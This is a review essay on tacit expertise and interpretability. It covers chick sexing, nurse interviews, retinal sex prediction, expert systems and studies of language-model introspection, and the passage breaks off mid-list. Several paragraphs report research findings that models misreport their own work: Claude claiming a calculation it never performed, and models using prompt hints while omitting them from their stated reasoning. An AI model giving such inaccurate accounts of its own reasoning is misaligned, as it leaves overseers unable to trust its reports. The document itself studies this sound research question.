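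Models can make mistakes that a human expert would not. Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a skin cancer diagnosis network on photographs of the same moles with and without surgical ink markings. The network correctly identified 84 percent of the harmless moles as benign when they were unmarked, but only 46 percent when they were marked. Doctors often mark moles that worry them, so ink may have been a good predictor of cancer in the training photographs, though a dermatologist would know that it is not a symptom.

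Accidental cues like this can also make a track record look better than it should. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1 percent of those from the other did. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Someone who knew only which of the first two systems each X-ray came from could have scored 0.86 on X-rays from those two. Zech and colleagues also showed that a network could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly.

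Human experts also pick up accidental cues, as the typhoid doctor and the birdwatchers did. But a doctor usually knows which cues could be related to disease and can discount the rest once they notice them. The skin cancer network had no such background knowledge to correct it.

A missing description matters more for a model's features than the comparison with doctors suggests. An undescribed feature that helps a model detect cancer might respond to a subtle texture like the one radiologists notice, or to the make of the scanner. Both would improve the model's score on familiar data, but only the texture would be likely to help at a new hospital.

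Researchers may not need a full description to distinguish a real signal from an accidental cue. Evans and colleagues could not name the signal in the mammograms, but they checked whether radiologists' ratings followed breast density and found that they did not. Researchers can similarly test an unlabelled feature by changing the scanner or adding ink to see whether the feature responds. But they have to think of an accidental cue before they can test for it, and a good label might have helped them do so.

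## What people and models say about how they do it

Radiologists can say very little about what they notice in half a second, but people usually have plenty to say about why they made a choice. In the 1970s, psychologists began to check such explanations against experiments that showed what had influenced people, and many of the explanations were wrong. Researchers have since found similar mistakes in what language models say about themselves.

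### Detergent, stockings and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise a list of word pairs. They had chosen some of the pairs to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. For example, students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they gave their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all remembered the list well. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

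Some of these students may have been right. If 10 percent would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it. The answers in another of the experiments are harder to defend. In that one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, though some may just have wanted to avoid looking foolish.

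According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by working out a plausible cause from theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, people find it plausible that they chose stockings for their quality, but not for their place on a table.

If this is right, outsiders should be able to guess the causes of a person's judgement as well as the person can. Nisbett tested this with a colleague named Bellows. Women read a file about someone applying for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed what effect each detail would have. The table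 gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match:

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers accurately reported what had influenced their judgments only when they were judging intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, and the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

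The correlations are less reliable than they look because each compares just five averages, one for each detail. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the data found evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The experiments therefore show that people's explanations can be wrong, but not that people never know why they did something.

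Nisbett and Wilson reversed Polanyi's remark, writing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". People who can't report how they exercise a skill can still offer an explanation. Simon's cook admitted that she had no system, but another cook might have confidently described one she did not use.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended reports in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task. Psychologists record and analyse these comments, a method known as protocol analysis. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report whatever is in their short-term memory at the time. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report intermediate results such as 315 (7 times 45), because they have to keep them in mind. There are no steps to report when they add 3 and 4, because the answer comes straight from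 long-term memory.

With practice, more and more steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory. Recognition never passes through it, because recognition takes as little as a twentieth of a second. This explains why de Groot's chess players could say which moves they were considering but much less about why those moves had occurred to them. Interviews with experts can therefore produce accurate reports that leave out most of what makes them experts.

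Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to catch people contradicting themselves while they thought aloud. Its participants sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8 percent of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule only 48.4 percent of the time. They seemed to know more than they could say. But someone who doesn't know where a card goes will still get it right half the time. If $k$ is the share of cards they really knew, then

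$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.718, \qquad k = 0.436$$

So they knew the right pile for about 44 percent of the cards, slightly less often than they stated a suitable rule. When two other psychologists repeated the study, people went against their stated choice of pile on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Nisbett and Wilson's participants, by contrast, answered questions afterwards, often about things they had never thought about. A shopper who sees one row of stockings has no memory of how she would have chosen from a different row. Ericsson and Simon concluded that people guess when they have nothing to remember. The two sides largely agree about skills, since Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results. On both accounts, people cannot observe the steps they have made automatic.

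### Letter strings and faces

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber reported that people can learn rules without being able to state them, which he called implicit learning. He had students memorise meaningless strings of letters and told them only afterwards that rules determined which letters could follow which. He then asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed the rules. They were right nearly 80 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent, but they could not say what the rules were.

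David Shanks and Mark St. John objected in 1994 that experimenters had often asked learners about the wrong thing. A learner who remembers that certain pairs of letters kept coming up can judge many new strings correctly without knowing the grammar, but will seem to know nothing if the experimenter asks about the grammar. Shanks and St. John proposed that a test of what people can report should ask about the information they use, and should be as sensitive as the task. When Don Dulany and his colleagues had people mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable, the marked letters accounted for their judgements.

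An observer may wrongly call a skill unreportable because the learner describes it differently from how the observer would. This mistake is less likely with ball catching, because some people could not even recognise the pattern they had just followed.

Asking people for a description can also make them worse at a task. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did something unrelated. Of those who had described the face, 38 percent then picked the robber out of a line-up, compared with 64 percent of the others. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

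Dozens of laboratories repeated the work in 2014. When people described the face straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, describing it lowered their success rate by about 4 percentage points. When they described it after the 20-minute wait, as in the experiment above, the drop was about 16 points. The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on timing, and both drops were smaller than the one Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had found.

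The face-recognition experiment is better evidence than Polanyi's pianist that attending to details can disrupt a skill. It also fits Ericsson and Simon's view that talking changes how people think only when it makes them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. But the experiment measured how well people recognised a face after describing it themselves. It didn't test whether someone else could have recognised the face from a good description, so it doesn't show that a face is indescribable.

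### How a model adds 36 and 59

Questioning a language model after it has answered cannot disturb the process that produced the answer. Researchers can also compare what the model says with what happened inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a stand-in for the model from features that are easier to label, traced how those features influenced one another, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

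When Claude adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once:

- On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude had reached 95 in this conversation and found the same two paths.

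Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, and nothing in its training made those explanations match its own method. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in a very similar way. Claude gave the standard account of how anyone adds, which someone who had never looked inside the model would also have guessed.

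The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. But they had good evidence that the exact path is real. They found that Claude used the same feature for 6 and 9 when it predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

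Claude cannot correctly report how it adds, but outsiders have described its method in a few sentences. The same is true of people catching balls. If a person or model cannot explain a skill correctly, that is no evidence that the skill is indescribable. But addition is an easy case, because people already have words for last digits and rough totals.

Models can also describe work they have not done. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily do. It claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model.

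*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares models with the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study. When experimenters put hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually left them out of their written reasoning, much as the students failed to mention "ocean" and "moon".

### Injected concepts

A model that gives one wrong explanation may still be able to report accurately on what is going on inside it in other cases. But a correct-sounding report is weak evidence of this ability, because models are trained on many descriptions of people's inner lives. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that, unless researchers know the right answer, a model that always claims to detect something scores as well as one that does detect it.

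*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) checked a model's reports about itself by planting a known concept in its activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a prompt asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the model's average activations for other words to get a pattern representing dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

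At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed that a concept had been injected and named it on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

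The model failed on most trials, though. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing any injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Success also depends on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts, and the model noticed 242 of them at least 32 percent of the time and the rest less often.

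A model may also hold information about its own state that it does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the open model Qwen-32B. The model's answers normally denied any injection, but its middle layers contained a clear signal that it had detected one, and this signal faded in the last few layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. Whether a model denies a change in its state may therefore depend on how researchers ask.

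Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such reports depend on the model's internal state but doubt that the model is observing that state. It might only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and no one altered its activations directly. Four open models often classified these trials as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference between prompting and injection. A very simple program could also report tampering whenever its activations grew unusually large, without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

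Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict their own activations. In one, a model was given sentences about good and bad behaviour and had to sort them by how its own activations responded. A simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence did at least as well. As in Nisbett and Wilson's test, an outsider could guess the answer, so the model's success was not evidence of self-knowledge.

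### Training models to report on themselves

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave a model preferences that an outsider could not guess. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices made by 100 imaginary characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers set the weights at random. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

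The weights the model stated correlated at 0.54 with those it actually used. The original GPT-4o, which had not learned the preferences, served as the outsider, and its guesses correlated at only 0.10. The researchers then trained the model to give correct reports for half of the characters, and its correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. Squaring the model's correlations shows that its reports accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the real weights before this training and about 55 percent after it. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the model introspects, and it may have stored facts about its preferences while learning them.

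Other studies compare a model's reports about itself with another model's guesses. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but struggled with long pieces of writing such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also found that leading models have special access to how they will behave, though success on one task did not reliably carry over to others.

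*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on their knowledge of grammar, among other things. The researchers asked each model which sentences were acceptable and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave those sentences. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. Chomsky's speakers cannot state their grammar either, but linguists use their judgements about sentences as evidence of it. The models' judgements seem to be weaker evidence of their own grammar.

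Training can enable a model to report a state when questioning alone does not. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern representing pain into language models. The pattern changed how a model behaved, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than control trials did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. But when they trained a model to name the state, it did so without error.

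Training a model to explain its own workings may also be easier than training another model to explain them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that self-explanation takes much less training data.

But nearly all of these experiments concern states that researchers could already describe, such as dust, pain or a preference for high ceilings, so they could check the model's answers against what they had put in. Lindsey also injected random patterns. Claude noticed 9 out of 100, and the words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had nothing clear in common. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but cannot be sure, because nobody knows what a random pattern represents in the model.

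Researchers who asked a model about an undescribed feature would be in the same position. The model might well give a fluent label, but they would have no correct label to compare it with. They would have to treat it like any other proposed label and check whether it predicts what happens when they change the feature. Natural language autoencoders raise a similar problem, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* likens their output to people's mistaken accounts of their own minds.

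## Putting an expert's skill into words from outside

Experts may leave out or misdescribe the cues they respond to, but researchers do not have to rely only on what experts say about their own skill. They can also watch experts at work, ask them about particular cases, compare their mistakes with other people's, or fit a formula to their judgments. These methods have put into words a good deal of skill that experts could not describe themselves, though rarely all of it.

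### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching, because males eat feed and lay no eggs. A rooster's comb appears only about a month later. In the late 1920s, the Japanese discovered a visible difference in newly hatched chicks, and by 1934 two American schools were training people to see it. The sexer gently opens the cloaca, the vent under the chick's tail, and examines a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 percent right.

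Many chick sexers say they don't know how they decide. Horsey quotes one describing a chick: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". The psychologist Irving Biederman studied a set of published photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the males. He and Margaret Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the part that mattered in each photograph. They report in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) that the male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or curves inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

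Some chick sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so sexers can put more of their skill into words than its reputation suggests. But none of the five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar tested remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their judgments.

Biederman and Shiffrar tested how much of the skill this difference explained by asking 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick to judge 18 photographs, nine of each sex. About half the participants then spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Everyone then judged the photographs again in a different order.

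| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not tested again |

After reading the sheet, the novices also made much the same mistakes as the professionals. For each of the 18 photographs, Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that got it right. The correlation between the novices' shares and the professionals' was 0.21 before the novices read the sheet and 0.82 afterward. Both figures are rough with only 18 photographs, but the increase is good evidence that the sheet described something the professionals respond to.

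It is weaker evidence that the professionals follow the rule on the sheet. In one photograph, the camera angle made a female's bead look as if it bulged, and all five professionals called the bird a male. Anyone who judges by the bead's shape would tend to make that mistake, whether they apply a rule or compare the bird with others they remember. In Quine's terms, the rule fits the professionals' verdicts but may not guide them.

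The novices never had to handle a chick, and Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that they could have matched the professionals at work. With a live chick, the professionals can vary the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bead changes, and most of them disliked working from photographs. The photographs came from a 1941 article by T. H. Canfield that illustrated rare and difficult types. If the types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks, the professionals would have scored about 84 percent and the novices who read the sheet about 90 percent.

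The sheet also left out most of what sexers spend years learning. The professionals said they had taken, on average, two and a half months to reach 95 percent accuracy and more than three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 percent. They spent much of that time learning rare types whose beads don't show the usual difference clearly. One sexer estimated that there were 45 types for each sex.

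These rare types matter a great deal commercially. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 90 percent accuracy would owe the hatchery $26 for every 1,000 chicks. A sexer with 98 percent accuracy would earn $2.80, and one with 99.4 percent would earn $7.84.

A description that covers most of a skill may therefore leave out the part people pay for. But nobody has shown that this part can't be described. Canfield had already photographed and classified many of the rare types, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of marked examples would help people learn them much faster. A fuller description of chick sexing would be a short rule followed by a long list of exceptions, like the lists Oskin suspects lie behind some units in language models.

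Horsey thinks the hard part is knowing where to look. People learn to recognise dogs and chairs without instruction because their attention naturally goes to the right features, but someone has to direct their attention to a chick's bead. This would explain why farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without discovering the difference. Experts can't always tell learners where to look. When Britain began training people to recognise aircraft in 1940, the enthusiasts who could already do it did not know how they had learned or how to teach others, so the training centres had to work by trial and error.

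### Interviewing nurses about particular babies

Some cues are hard to point to because they are spread over several signs and many hours. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. Kahneman and Klein recount that the nurses could not at first describe how they did this. By asking about specific babies, the researchers identified cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

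Militello (1995) describes this kind of interview in detail in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*. She asked 14 experienced nurses and five newer ones about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that affects premature babies and killed 20 to 40 percent of those who had it. Each nurse recalled a baby she had correctly suspected of having the disease. She and the interviewer drew a timeline and marked every point where she had changed her mind about the baby's condition. The interviewer then asked what she had noticed, thought and done at each one. Nurses also described false alarms and cases they had missed.

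By counting the signs that nurses mentioned at different levels of concern, Militello arrived at three rules:

- If a baby has one or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly, watch for more.
- If two or more early bowel signs appear together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, tell a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- If a late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured belly, call a doctor immediately.

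Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. Almost any single early sign can have a harmless explanation, so experienced nurses checked it against the baby's history and looked for other signs. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of similar studies, also found that nurses follow patterns of subtle signs over time.

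These interviews are weaker evidence than the chick-sexing experiment. The nurses already knew how each case had ended, and may have attributed their early suspicions to signs that seemed important only later. Militello did not test whether the rules help nurses catch the disease sooner. She also found few differences between the experienced and newer nurses, so the rules may not capture what makes someone an expert. One of the signs of infection on her list is "look of the baby", which doesn't describe what a new nurse should look for in the baby's appearance.

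### Formulas that predict a judge

Psychologists can also skip the interview and fit a formula to an expert's verdicts. Suppose a clinical psychologist reads patients' scores on a personality test and rates how likely each patient is to be psychotic rather than neurotic. A researcher can then look for the weights $b$ that best reproduce the ratings from the scores $x$:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

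Paul Hoffman argued in 1960 that a formula like this could predict a judge's verdicts without describing how the judge reached them. He called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. A judge and a formula can likewise give the same answers by different means.

A formula fitted to an expert's judgements may be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when this should happen and tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the formulas fitted to those judgements reached 0.31. A psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, but the formula always applies the same weights.

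The exact weights often hardly matter. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even formulas with random weights could beat real judges, as long as each score counted in the right direction. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* later described a formula that gave equal weight to graduate applicants' exam scores, grades and college selectivity. Its scores correlated 0.48 with how teaching staff later rated the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements.

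If such different weights can all predict well, a formula's success is poor evidence of how the judge thinks. The results show that people can feel they are weighing a case in a complicated way when a plain sum would do better. But the clinicians and the committee were not very accurate, so the results don't show that a simple formula could replace a reliable expert.

### Reading a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

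Neural networks have learned to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, something ophthalmologists could not do. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network trained on about 1.8 million images did this with an AUC of 0.97. The skill has little medical use, but it is a good test of whether people can describe what only a machine has learned to detect.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on only about 3,300 images to classify eyes as male or female. To find clues to how it worked, they made heat maps of the areas that most affected its classification and altered photographs so that it would classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve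 leaves the eye, stood out more.

From these clues, the researchers listed 14 specific ways male and female eyes might differ. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, with more branches and junctions. The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

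These differences are real but small. Male eyes averaged about 349 vessel junctions and female eyes about 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone shown one eye of each sex who always picked the one with more junctions as male would be right about 58 percent of the time. None of the other four differences was larger relative to the variation between eyes.

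Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The participants saw 100 pairs of eyes and picked the male eye in each pair. Before training, the ophthalmologists got 51.6 percent right and the others 52.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 percent and the others 66.2 percent, so years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage.

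These scores can be compared with the network's AUC, which is also the chance of picking out the male in a random pair. The network scored 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another, so people did about as well or slightly worse. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. But people and the network could have scored the same while getting different eyes right. A comparison of their mistakes, like the one Biederman and Shiffrar made, would be better evidence.

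We also don't know how much the description itself helped. The training included 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each, and no group did the practice without the description.

Researchers have since closed some of the gap between people's descriptions and the best networks. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, use a formula that combines 42 measurements of each eye, including the angles of its vessels, the shape of its optic disc and its colour in nine places. They compare its score of 80.4 percent with 97 percent for Poplin's network. They call these figures accuracies, but both are AUCs, so they can go in the same table as the results for pairs:

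| Who or what judged the eyes | Chance of identifying the male in a pair |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 66% and 73% |
| Formula with 42 measurements | 80% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 97% |

The studies used different photographs, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the gap between 80 and 97 percent is large, and Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes. Ophthalmologists chose what to measure, so the network may not use the same features.

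Ipek Oruc, who led the 2023 study, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that people's remaining errors show there are more differences to discover. Some newer work suggests where to look. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks on images of the eyes of people with diabetic eye disease. Their heat maps highlighted the macula, the centre of the retina, in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The maps don't show which features in those regions the networks used. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women's retinas are thinner at the macula after allowing for the length of the eye, though a photograph does not measure thickness directly.

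Researchers can also ask a doctor to describe individual features of a network. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from RETFound, a large model trained on retinal images. For 19 of these features, an ophthalmologist saw the six photographs that most activated each one, with the active areas marked. She was not told why the features had been chosen. She judged 13 medically meaningful and located them on structures such as the optic disc and the vessels. An automated method had already flagged four of the other six as responding to the border or quality of the image.

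Sharma chose features that were good at predicting eye diseases or age, so this work does not explain how networks recognise sex. Sharma also did not test whether the ophthalmologist's descriptions could predict a feature's activity in new photographs. The best networks' ability to recognise sex from a retina therefore remains largely undescribed, but people have described enough of it since 2023 that there is little reason to think it cannot be described.

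### The rise and failure of expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to turn experts' knowledge into computer programs called expert systems. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The program then applied the rules to new cases.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred rules to identify serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 test by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists rated 65 percent of its recommendations for meningitis patients as acceptable. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent on the same cases. MYCIN was never routinely used. Another expert system, XCON, was, and the computer company Digital relied on it for years to work out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON grew to thousands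 of rules, which staff had to keep revising as the products changed.

Expert systems did well in a few narrow fields but did not lead to general AI. Cheng argues that they failed because rules could capture only the shallowest layer of what experts know. Cheng also cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who called the return of tacit knowledge to AI "Polanyi's revenge".

Expert systems may also have failed for other reasons. Interviewing experts was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called acquiring knowledge the field's bottleneck. Large sets of rules were hard to maintain, and the programs lacked the everyday knowledge to handle cases their designers had not foreseen. Most also could not see or hear, so doctors using MYCIN had to type in the patient's symptoms.

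Interviewing experts for their rules would also miss much of their skill if Ericsson and Simon are right that recognition leaves nothing for experts to report. An outsider who studied the experts' performance might still find what the interviews missed, as Biederman and Shiffrar did. The failure of expert systems is good evidence that people could not write enough rules by hand in the 1980s, but much weaker evidence that nobody ever could.

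### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng uses this history to argue that the most valuable abilities of language models are the ones nobody can explain. The argument starts from an assumption that it then tries to refute:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. They would have a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does with every possible input.
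3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules could not cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that rules can explain only what expert systems could already do, and that a language model's value lies in the rest.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any possible set of readable rules, but the evidence for step 4 concerns the systems people actually built. Their weakness doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be weak. A rule set that fully described a modern language model would, by definition, do everything the model does.

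In one sense, such a rule set already exists. A language model runs on a digital computer, which carries out a finite list of simple instructions on numbers of limited precision. A person could read any one of those instructions and carry it out with pencil and paper. Nobody could read and understand billions of them, but that makes the length of the description the obstacle, and Cheng insists that the problem is not one of quantity.

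Cheng's deeper reason is that everything in an expert's skill depends on everything else at once, as with Cook Ding's wrist, blade and bone, while written rules come in separate pieces. Yet people can describe many systems of this kind. The planets all pull on one another, so each one's path depends on the paths of all the others, and Newton's law of gravity describes this in one line. Calculating where the planets will be takes many small steps and is never exact, but it is accurate enough to land a spacecraft on Mars. Cheng counts formulas like Newton's as only approximations to a continuous world, but an approximation that predicts this well is a successful description by any ordinary standard.

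Readable descriptions can also do more than a 1980s rule base because readers can use their own abilities to interpret them. Cheng gives the example of a watermelon, whose shape everyone can recognise but no geometric term describes exactly. The instruction sheet for chick sexing described a male's bead as round, like a ball or a watermelon. The comparison helped readers because they could already recognise those shapes, but an expert system that could not see could not have used it.

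Cheng also rules out help from machines, arguing that a language model cannot fully explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms powerful enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. It does not stop a system from containing a complete description of itself. Some short programs, for example, print their own entire code.

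People can test an explanation without understanding where it came from. Biederman and Shiffrar could find out whether their rule helped novices without knowing how Carlson's brain worked. The same reasoning answers Cheng's objection that if a larger model explained a smaller one, someone would have to explain the larger model in turn.

Even if no readable set of rules could cover everything a model does, the part left over would not necessarily be the valuable part. Cheng cites *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which proves the more modest and more plausible claim that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. How much those errors matter depends on the task. In chick sexing, the cases that the short rule misses matter a great deal, because hatcheries demand near-perfect accuracy. In another of Biederman and Shiffrar's examples, soldiers have to tell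 NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones, and a one-sentence rule about the shape of the turret sorts all seven tank models correctly.

Cheng's conclusion also has the odd consequence that an ability can stop being valuable once someone describes it, even if the ability itself hasn't changed. Poplin's network produced the same outputs before and after Delavari and colleagues discovered that male eyes have more vessel junctions. If the network uses junctions, then on Cheng's view part of its ability lost its value with that discovery. Cheng could reply that this part was never valuable, because a simple program could have counted junctions all along. But nobody knew to write that program until researchers got the idea from a network.

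Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific value and can help people find a model's most dangerous blind spots. Cheng also recommends limiting what a model can do, for example by restricting its access to files and the internet, instead of relying on training to make it behave well. This advice does not depend on the argument about expert systems, because it applies to any powerful system that people cannot yet explain well enough to trust, even if they may be able to later.

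## Putting a model's internal states into words

The argument from precedent holds only if some of a model's skill depends on internal states that resist labels. Unlabelled features are weak evidence for this, because the sparse autoencoder that produced them may have divided the activation in the wrong places. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that translates a whole activation into English without using features. That method, recent studies of why labels fail, and research on chess networks are all evidence about how much inside a model people really can't describe.

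### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model they were studying. It works in four steps:

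1. The researchers run the model on some text and record its activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe this activation. The activation sits in the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
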